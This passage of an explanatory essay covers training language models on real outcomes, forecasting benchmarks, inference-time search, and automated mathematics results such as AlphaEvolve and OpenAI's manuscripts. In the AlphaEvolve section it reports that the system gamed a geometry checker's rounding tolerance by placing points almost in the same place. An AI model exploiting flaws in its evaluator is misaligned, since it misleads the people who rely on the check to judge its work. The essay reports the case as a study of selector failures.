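The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by setting *p* equal to *q*. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether 70% was right, but over thousands of questions, honest probabilities receive the most reward.

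Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability, and was rewarded according to its Brier score.

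Standard GRPO made the model badly overconfident because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event happens one time in ten, and the model forecasts 0% in one attempt and 10% in another. When the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast scores 0 and the 10% forecast scores −0.01. When it does happen, they score −1 and −0.81. Dividing by the standard deviation ignores how much larger the second gap is, so the better forecast always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. The 0% forecast is better nine times in ten, so its average advantage is +0.8. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.005, and training correctly favours the 10% forecast.

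After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Turtel and colleagues got their best results with the ReMax algorithm, which also omits the division, after adding 100,000 automatically generated questions to the training data. The table gives scores on 1,265 later questions, where lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen.

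| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining seven forecasts usually helps by itself, so training doesn't account for the whole gain. A version trained with ReMax on just the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The market still did far better than every model.

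The 10,000 outcomes carry at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.2 kilobytes, so the model can hardly have learned much about politics or sport from them. More plausibly, it learned how much weight to give the evidence it had, which would fit the improvement in calibration.

### Keeping the future out

These experiments depend on keeping the answers from the model. Turtel and colleagues tested only on forecasts dated after the last training question had been settled, and used another model to check for headlines that revealed too much. They also trained on each question only once. When they repeated questions, the model began to memorise the events instead of learning to forecast them.

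Questions can also leak their own answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Such questions are harder to get right by luck than yes-or-no questions. But more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The final set had about 52,000 questions.

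Search engines are another source of leaks, since publishers update old articles and later events can affect the ranking of results. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model nothing from the last month before a question's resolution date. They trained on events up to April 2025 and tested on events from May to August. Qwen3, the model they started from, has no published training cutoff, but its developers released the weights in April 2025, so its training text can't include the test events.

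The choice of reward also affected how often models answered "Unknown". Under a version of the Brier score for open questions, a correct answer given with confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, barely more than the zero it gets for "Unknown" with no confidence. Models trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When a correct answer earned one extra point, the average for the same guess rose to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

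The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the combined measure of accuracy and confidence, though several larger models gave the right answer more often. The 8-billion-parameter model's calibration also improved on general science and factual questions unrelated to forecasting. This is good evidence that judgement learned from outcomes can carry over to other subjects.

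In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid leaks more directly by asking about events whose outcomes nobody can know yet. At 20:00 each day, their system gives a model questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model has to search the web before it answers. The next evening, the system looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the weights. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. However, the questions have to resolve quickly, which excludes most of what people want forecast. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) recommend that all such studies test on questions that were still open during training.

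### Learning where to look

In the experiments by Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues, software collected the evidence, and the model learned only how to use it. In FutureWorld, the model searches for evidence itself. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let the model choose its own searches during training, but on questions about past events. For each of 2,113 Polymarket questions, the model could search up to three times, read pages and request financial data, while filters removed anything from after the cutoff date.

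The model improved most clearly in calibration and in finishing the task. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Its search attempts also fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing.

Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model beat every larger model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, better than any of them. The questions were deliberately hard, because the researchers left out any on which the market was nearly certain. Even so, these scores are weak evidence of skill at predicting events. The models scored much better, between 0.186 and 0.215, when they could see the market price, but then they mostly moved towards the crowd's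 forecast, which scored 0.189.

### AI forecasters against people

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. The questions covered topics such as the oil price and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

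The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters. In a separate tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 relative to the professionals, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds the best systems about level with top human forecasters, but the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

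These results are weaker evidence about training on outcomes than they might seem. In March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic wrote that the most successful tournament systems had so far combined an ordinary language model with software that gathers evidence for it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, another forecasting company, says he thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, and that its great advantage is doing a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

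Much of this evidence is text that people wrote after the model's training data ended. It can correct an outdated belief, but it is second-hand and carries any errors that journalists and officials made. Information about the outcome that settles a question usually comes from such text too.

Forecasting also covers only part of practical judgement. Choosing between two policies requires knowing what would happen under each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Training on outcomes can't easily fix this, because a government that adopts one policy never learns what the other would have done. Experiments can supply only some of the missing outcomes, because most decisions happen only once.

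### The case for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton think that systems should get most of their knowledge from this kind of feedback. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes agents that would act and learn over years instead of in short conversations, and would be rewarded according to the consequences of their actions. A health assistant's reward might come from the user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton don't exclude human opinions, but they distinguish someone who rates a cake after eating it from someone who only reads the recipe. The person who only reads it has to rely on what people already believe about recipes, not on how the cake turned out.

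The argument is strongest where existing knowledge is wrong or missing. AlphaGo Zero's results support the argument, since the program became stronger than the version that started from human games.

In practice, collecting outcomes from the real world is slow. FutureWorld keeps about 500 questions a day, and at that rate it would take 27 years to collect as many outcomes as AlphaGo Zero got from its first three days of games. Simulators are faster, but somebody has to write their rules. An agent that started without any text would also have little to learn from at first, because it couldn't read the question or the result.

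For now, models trained on text are the practical starting point, and every trained forecaster described here began as one. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes Mantic's experiment, which scored forecasts on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always predicting the past rate of similar events scored 22.3. A text-trained model with Mantic's research and tools scored 38.6 before any training on outcomes, and training on about 10,000 questions raised this to 45.8. Without the research and tools, training added only 3 points.

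Silver and Sutton could reply that starting from text doesn't limit how far a model can improve through experience. That seems right, and 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes are very little experience. But the existing results support using experience in addition to text, and don't yet show that it can replace text outside games.

### When a measurement contradicts the text

An observation can contradict everything in the corpus on a subject, but the model still has to decide what the observation means. Suppose a liquid boils at 111 °C, but every handbook lists 120 °C because they all copied the same misprint. A model that controls a laboratory boils a sample, and the thermometer reads 111 °C.

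Suppose the model starts out 99% confident in the handbooks, and a reading of 111 °C is 20 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. The reading is possible even if they are right, because the thermometer might be faulty or the sample impure. The odds that the handbooks are wrong rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. The model concludes that the thermometer probably reads low.

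If the laboratory has only that thermometer and that sample, ten more readings of 111 °C add almost no evidence that the thermometer is accurate, because a faulty one would also give the same reading every time. The model wrongly dismisses the measurement, but its conclusion is reasonable given the evidence.

Now suppose the model can use a different thermometer and a fresh sample. If the second reading is also 111 °C and its possible faults are unrelated to the first one's, the odds rise to 400 to 99, or 80%. A third independent reading raises them to 8,000 to 99, or about 99%, and the model should then treat the handbooks as wrong. Low air pressure could still have affected all three readings. The model's corpus includes both this reason for discounting them and a way to test it, which is to check a barometer.

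About five independent readings would overcome even a one-in-a-million prior. A greater danger is that the model treats a thousand handbooks that all copied the same misprint as a thousand independent measurements. It could then be too confident in the misprinted value for any realistic number of readings to correct it.

Language models don't usually do this calculation explicitly, and they can misread what they observe. Afifi and colleagues include one of their trained model's attempts to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The forecast date was 11 June 2026, but the model reasoned as if the 2024 election hadn't happened yet. It searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and listed as uncertain what he would do if elected. It gave a probability of 20% and earned a good score because no meeting took place. In training, that score would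 have reinforced the outdated reasoning along with the forecast, so outcomes can correct a model's probabilities without correcting its false beliefs about the world.

### Discoveries that need a new hypothesis

The boiling-point example is easy in one respect, because "the handbooks are wrong" is an obvious hypothesis. Evidence can only shift a reasoner's confidence among the explanations it has thought of. If none of them is right, more measurements can make them all look wrong without suggesting a better one.

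In *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), Zahavy argues that language models can't take this further step, from a surprising result to a new basic assumption. They are good at inferring rules from examples and increasingly good at deriving consequences from rules. His example of the missing step is Einstein, who imagined how gravity would seem to an observer in a falling elevator. Zahavy thinks the idea depended on bodily experience, which a model trained on text doesn't have, and suggests training models in simulated worlds where they can act.

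Balani and Panda (2026) mention two replies to Zahavy in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. One is that physicists later reached Einstein's equations by another, largely deductive route. The other is that some discoveries involve recognising that two known structures are the same, which doesn't require a body. Balani and Panda add their own example, Max Planck's work in 1900 on the light that hot objects give off.

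In the classical theory, light of every frequency gets the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Since there is no highest frequency, the total is infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light of frequency ν only in units of hν, where *h* is another constant. The average then becomes

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

When the unit is a tenth of kT, this is 0.95 kT, close to the classical value. When the unit is ten times kT, it is about 0.0005 kT, so the high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total is finite.

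Balani and Panda argue that Planck could not have drawn his assumption from the data or from classical physics, and that he adopted it because keeping the old theory had become unbearable. They propose that a system can generate a new axiom only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows with their size. A language model uses the same amount of electricity for a wrong answer as for a right one, so on this view it is under no pressure to revise its assumptions.

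The observation about electricity is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Balani and Panda acknowledge that they have no direct measurement of the error's physical effect on Planck, and nothing suggests that his brain used more energy because classical physics was wrong. Training with the Brier score also penalizes larger errors more, and this forces a model to change. The penalty isn't physical, but Balani and Panda don't explain why it would need to be. A better version of their point is that this pressure exists only during training. If a model with fixed weights encounters an anomaly in use, it can revise what it writes but not what it has learned.

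Historians usually tell Planck's story differently, too. In the autumn of 1900, new measurements by Rubens and Kurlbaum showed that the accepted formula failed at long wavelengths. Planck found a formula that fitted and then looked for a way to derive it. The infinite total became a famous problem only later. On this account, the discovery began with a measurement, as Silver and Sutton would expect. Its central idea also had a precedent. Ludwig Boltzmann had already divided energy into small units to make arrangements of molecules easier to count. Planck's new step was to give the units a fixed size. If a new hypothesis can come from an old technique in this way, a model that has learned the technique might also produce the hypothesis.

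That possibility remains largely untested. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests whether models can do the first two, which are to drop their usual answer when stated constraints rule it out and then to give a correct one. Several models could. But the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Planck had to decide which assumption to give up. A closer test would be to give the measurements of 1900 to a capable model trained only on earlier text, let it request more measurements, and see whether it proposes discrete units of energy without a hint.

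## Searching for answers at the time of use

In inference-time search, a *proposer*, nearly always a language model, produces candidate answers, and a *selector* keeps some and discards the rest. The selector may be the same model, another model, or a program such as a test suite. If a model had one chance in a thousand on each attempt of proposing Planck's idea that energy comes in fixed units, 5,000 attempts would almost certainly include it, but the selector would still have to pick it out from thousands of worse ideas.

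### What proposes and what selects

The simplest kind of search happens within one long answer. A model may write that the `best` program looks correct, test it on negative numbers, and change its verdict. The model proposes both verdicts and chooses between them.

In a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on the `best` program in 60% of its attempts. A majority of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of its attempts, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. Voting makes the model give its usual answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is true. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score in competition mathematics, probably because the model's wrong answers were scattered over many numbers.

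Best-of-N scores N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. To repair the `best` program, a model could write eight versions, and software could run the tests on each and return one that passes. When there are no tests, developers often use a second model to score the candidates.

Tree search, which AlphaZero uses, scores unfinished answers, so it can drop a bad start early. If a proof takes ten steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right, there are ten billion possible proofs. A selector that recognises each correct step would need to check at most 100 options.

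Evolutionary search starts with a candidate that already works, creates modified versions of it, scores them, and repeats the process with the best ones. Small improvements can therefore build up over thousands of rounds.

| Form of search | What proposes | What selects |
|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning | The model | The same model, as it writes |
| Majority vote | The model | How often the model gives each answer |
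| Best-of-N | The model | A test suite, a proof checker or a scoring model |
| Tree search | The model, one step at a time | A score for each unfinished answer |
| Evolutionary search | The model, by changing earlier candidates | A program that scores each candidate |

A search can correct mistakes in the corpus only to the extent that its selector, the step that chooses among candidate answers, can detect them. Suppose two thieves are trying to open a four-digit lock. One tries birthdays first, because people often choose them, and the other tries codes at random. They will probably take different amounts of time, but the lock opens only for the right code, whatever either thief believes. A proof checker works like the lock, whereas a majority vote is more like asking the thieves which code they think is most likely.

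The proposer still matters, because few searches can try every candidate. The lock has only 10,000 codes, but no computer could try every text as long as a short proof. A model trained on a different corpus might never propose the right proof. So what a search finds depends on the corpus even when the selector is independent. But a false consensus in the corpus can't make a proof checker accept a wrong proof, though it can easily mislead a selector that learned its standards from the same text.

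### When the selector makes mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's candidate answers are right, and the selector accepts all of these and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Sampling more candidates gives more accepted answers, but the same share of them are wrong.

In general, if a fraction *p* of the candidates are right, and the selector accepts a fraction *a* of the right ones and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

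ap / (ap + f(1 − p)).

This share is high only if *f* is much smaller than *p*. If only one candidate in 10,000 is right, 99% of what the same selector accepts will be wrong. A selector that is good enough for homework may therefore be nearly useless for research, where few candidates are right.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same 1% error rate, it would pass the 100 right candidates and only about one of the 99 wrong ones. If it misses the same flaws, perhaps because both checks learned from the same text, it could pass all 99 wrong ones.

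Best-of-N, which returns the candidate with the highest score, can also become less accurate when it has more candidates to choose from. Suppose one candidate in ten is right, and one in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. Best-of-N then returns a right answer 10% of the time with one candidate, 65% with ten, and 95% with 50. This drops to 37% with 1,000 candidates and almost zero with 10,000, because the candidates then nearly always include a high-scoring wrong answer.

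### Using the model's own probabilities

A search can work without an outside selector by favouring answers to which the model itself assigns high probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This makes probable answers much more probable and nearly eliminates unlikely ones.

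Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from lowering the *temperature*, the usual way of making a model more predictable. Low temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, without regard to what comes later. Suppose opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings, 0.4 and 0.6, and rescaling gives A a 31% chance. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A's chance is 57%. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours an opening with one likely continuation over an opening with several less likely ones.

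Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened probabilities by repeated rewriting. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The procedure then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each. It always keeps the new version if it scores higher, and sometimes keeps it otherwise, so that the search is less likely to get stuck. After ten attempts, the model continues with the next block.

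The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly with one final answer per question.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Repeated rewriting | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in mathematics. The programming comparison also favours the search, because the rival model had trained only on mathematics. The same training lowered the programming score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so outscoring the rival in programming is weak evidence for the search. Repeated rewriting also generated almost nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

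Even so, the search nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics without any new training, which supports the view that rewards mostly select among abilities the base model already has. The search can't correct errors in the corpus, however, because the model's probabilities come from the corpus. If a model trained on the flat-earth society's text gives "flat" a probability of 90% and "round" 10%, raising both to the fourth power makes "flat" more than 99.9% likely. Karan and Du acknowledge that the most probable reasoning isn't necessarily the best.

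### Models that inherit inconsistent beliefs

A language model may even assign high probability to statements that contradict one another. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, mention a model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They suggest that a model can pick up such contradictions from authors who are each consistent.

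Three authors might disagree about the heights of Anna, Bea and Cleo. One thinks the order from tallest to shortest is Anna, Bea, Cleo. Another thinks it is Bea, Cleo, Anna, and the third thinks it is Cleo, Anna, Bea. Two of the three believe that Anna is taller than Bea, two that Bea is taller than Cleo, and two that Cleo is taller than Anna. A model that adopts the majority view on each pair will end up with three claims that can't all be true. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*.

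Betz and Richardson tested the idea on 120 simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of items from a list of 200 and wrote about it in a simple artificial language. The researchers trained a new model on 100,000 texts from each society, then measured its confidence in statements such as "item 2 ranks above item 9".

The models' confidence closely followed the share of authors who agreed with a statement, as long as most authors had a view on it and could express it. Some models violated up to a fifth of the constraints that a consistent ranking must satisfy. Models tended to be less consistent when their authors' combined votes were also less consistent, with a correlation of 0.54. This fits the explanation, but much of the inconsistency could have other causes.

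Next, the researchers had each model write out what followed from some of its strongest beliefs, kept the text the model scored highest, and trained the model on it. They repeated this 600 times. In one group of societies, the share of broken constraints fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement. The models sometimes reached conclusions they had considered unlikely, and training on these conclusions made the rest of their beliefs consistent with them.

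This shows that a model can remove contradictions without outside help. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs became more accurate because, as Betz and Richardson point out, the experiment had no true ranking to compare them with.

Removing a contradiction can make a model less accurate. Suppose Anna is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cleo. A model with all three majority beliefs is right about those two comparisons but wrong that Cleo is taller than Anna. Reversing the false belief makes all three true, but reversing either of the others leaves only one true. If the model picks which belief to reverse at random, it ends up with 1.67 true beliefs on average, fewer than the two it started with. The repair improves accuracy on average only if the model picks the false belief more than half the time.

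The number of authors behind each belief might help the model choose between conflicting beliefs. If the authors formed their views independently and are usually right, the belief with the least support is the most likely to be false. The same approach would do harm in the flat-earth society, where far more authors vouch for the flat Earth than for the star tables. A model that noticed the conflict between the two could restore consistency by rejecting the tables.

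Consistency is more clearly useful when a model learns something true from outside. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson gave similar models new evidence and found that training the models on texts they had generated helped them adjust related beliefs. For example, if a model learned from a reliable measurement that Anna is taller than Cleo, it could work out which of its other beliefs to reconsider.

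### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a program to select among candidate solutions. A person supplies working code and an evaluator, which runs the code and scores it. The system puts earlier versions and their scores into a prompt, and Gemini models propose changes. The evaluator scores each new version, and the system stores the best ones in a database for use in later prompts.

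One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and applying a 1969 method by Volker Strassen twice takes 49. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the formulas and checking that they give the right product, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether any author in Gemini's training text thought 48 was possible.

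The evaluator can also be a simulator. DeepMind used one based on past workloads to find a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. An inaccurate simulator could have favoured a poor rule, but DeepMind could then check the chosen rule in real use.

People write the evaluators, and a strong search is good at finding mistakes in them. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Tao described a geometry problem that called for points at equal distances. Their checker allowed for tiny rounding errors, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the checker counted the distances as equal. The researchers noticed because the answer looked absurd to anyone who knew what the problem was for.

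### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test designed to measure how often a search fails, which successes like AlphaEvolve's don't show. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and significant. Epoch, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt counted only if it produced a proof or disproof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used.

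A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, disproving one with a counterexample for $218 and proving the other for $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

These are unusually clear examples of a model going beyond what people had written. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and no tested model had a published training cutoff later than June. The checking software accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the statement Epoch had supplied, using only permitted axioms. However, Astra had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so it may well have built its proofs from other people's methods.

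Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts at one, all four at another, two of four at a third, and one of three at each of the remaining two. It made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems and solved none. The whole effort cost more than $220,000.

A reliable selector can't supply a correct proof that the model never proposes. More attempts might have produced more correct proofs, since 172 attempts at 63 problems is fewer than three each, and a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. Some attempts may also have found a good argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean. An 18-page proof about the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, took 1.2 million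 lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a much larger search by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

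About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on checks by the model and OpenAI, and on whatever they could verify themselves.

The unchecked results should be treated with caution because even a small error rate in the model's own checking could let through many wrong proofs. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and produced wrong proofs for the other 3,700. If its checking accepted 1% of the wrong proofs, it would have presented 37 of them along with the 300 right ones. If its checking accepted 10%, it would have presented 370 wrong proofs, more than the number of right ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rates, but publishing the problems the model failed to solve would help people estimate them.

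Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but such early corrections are a poor guide to how many errors remain.

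Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). His estimate seems reasonable given an earlier test, First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI first said its model had probably solved six, then withdrew one of those claims, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

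### What a formal check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it matches the written proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

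The formal statement may also be weaker than the public claim. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, and presented this as part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the Lean proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If the post is right, Lean correctly accepted the proof, but OpenAI described it wrongly.

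Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by Astra with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The model might not have had those ideas to try if it hadn't been trained on the papers or been able to look them up.

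### What a search leaves behind

A search doesn't change the model that carries it out. If a model proposes the right proof once in 100 attempts and Lean picks it out, the two together can solve the problem. After the search, the model will still be wrong 99 times in 100 without Lean. Similarly, AlphaEvolve stores its progress on a problem in its database of programs, and Gemini's weights stay the same.

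Search improves the model's own judgement only if developers train the model on the results. DeepMind did this with AlphaZero and AlphaProof. Developers can likewise train a language model to imitate the answers that a selector accepted, then search again with the improved model.

When a selector is imperfect, the result depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a model is trained with the selector that accepts every right candidate and 1% of the wrong ones, and that training makes its new candidates match the accepted ones exactly. After one round, about half of its candidates are right. If the selector's mistakes are random, it rejects 99% of the wrong half in the next round, so 99% of the candidates it accepts are right.

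The outcome is different if the wrong candidates that got through all share a flaw that the selector always misses. The selector will keep accepting them, so further rounds will never raise the share of right answers above one half. The model will also propose the flawed answers far more often than before training. A selector that learned from a corpus is likely to miss every instance of a flaw that the whole corpus overlooks.

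The results of a search can also end up in later models' training data. Epoch expects this to happen to published solutions to its 68 problems, and plans to leave those problems out when it compares later models. OpenAI's manuscripts will presumably end up in training data too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the company keeps old versions public when it corrects a paper. Later models may therefore learn from the errors as well as the corrections.

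## Judgements about values and quality, where no check exists

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it can't show that the theorem was worth proving. When OpenAI published the results it considered significant, it didn't use a proof checker to select them. Similarly, tests can show that two repairs to the `best` program both return the right number, and a timer can show which one runs faster, but neither can show whether speed matters more than code a beginner can read.

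### Why no test settles what is worth having

Many people conclude that a model's evaluative judgement has to come from people. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A check reports what is the case, such as whether a program passed or what a thermometer reads.
2. Facts of that kind don't settle what is worth having unless somebody adds a standard of worth.
3. The only standards available are the ones people hold, which reach a model through the corpus, through ratings and through the choice of rewards.
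4. So a model's evaluative judgement comes from people.

The second step comes from David Hume, who argued that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Some philosophers disagree. For example, if being good consists in making lives go better, then facts about how lives go would settle what is good. But developers can't use a test suite to confirm any such view of goodness, so it doesn't give them a verifier.

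The argument applies to fewer judgements than it seems to, because many evaluative judgements rest on factual ones. Doctors once bled patients with fevers and thought it good treatment. Records of who recovered could correct that judgement without changing anybody's opinion that recovery is good, and the same records could correct a model trained on the doctors' textbooks. The only disagreements that no check can resolve are those that remain once the facts are settled.

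The third step is the weakest. A model can have preferences that nobody wrote down, such as favouring whichever answer comes second when it judges a pair, but nobody would accept that as a standard of worth. What agents learn from dealing with one another is a better candidate.

Suppose two agents trade repeatedly, and each can keep its side of the bargain or cheat. Each earns 3 points if both keep it and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. After each round they meet again with probability δ, and an agent that has been cheated once cheats from then on. Keeping every bargain earns an average total of 3/(1 − δ) points, and cheating from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.8, keeping every bargain earns 15 points and cheating earns 9. An agent could learn to keep its bargains from the points alone, without having read anything about honesty.

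So an agent can learn something like honesty from the results of cooperating, but it learns it as a way to earn points, and whoever set up the game decided what earns them. When the chance of another round with the same partner (δ) is 0.3, cheating earns 5.4 points and keeping the bargain earns 4.3, so agents trained the same way learn to cheat anyone they are unlikely to meet again. Most people would call that worse conduct, but the game's results don't show that it is.

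The results can also leave a question of fairness open. Say two agents each demand a share of ten coins, and each gets what it demands only if the demands total ten or less. If one always demands seven, the other does best by demanding three. A split of seven and three is therefore as stable as an equal one, and the agents will learn either from experience, depending on how they start.

A model that works with people receives their thanks and complaints as feedback. It might learn from them that its users dislike a kind of tact that every etiquette book recommends. Its judgement would then depend less on the corpus, but it would still depend as much on people.

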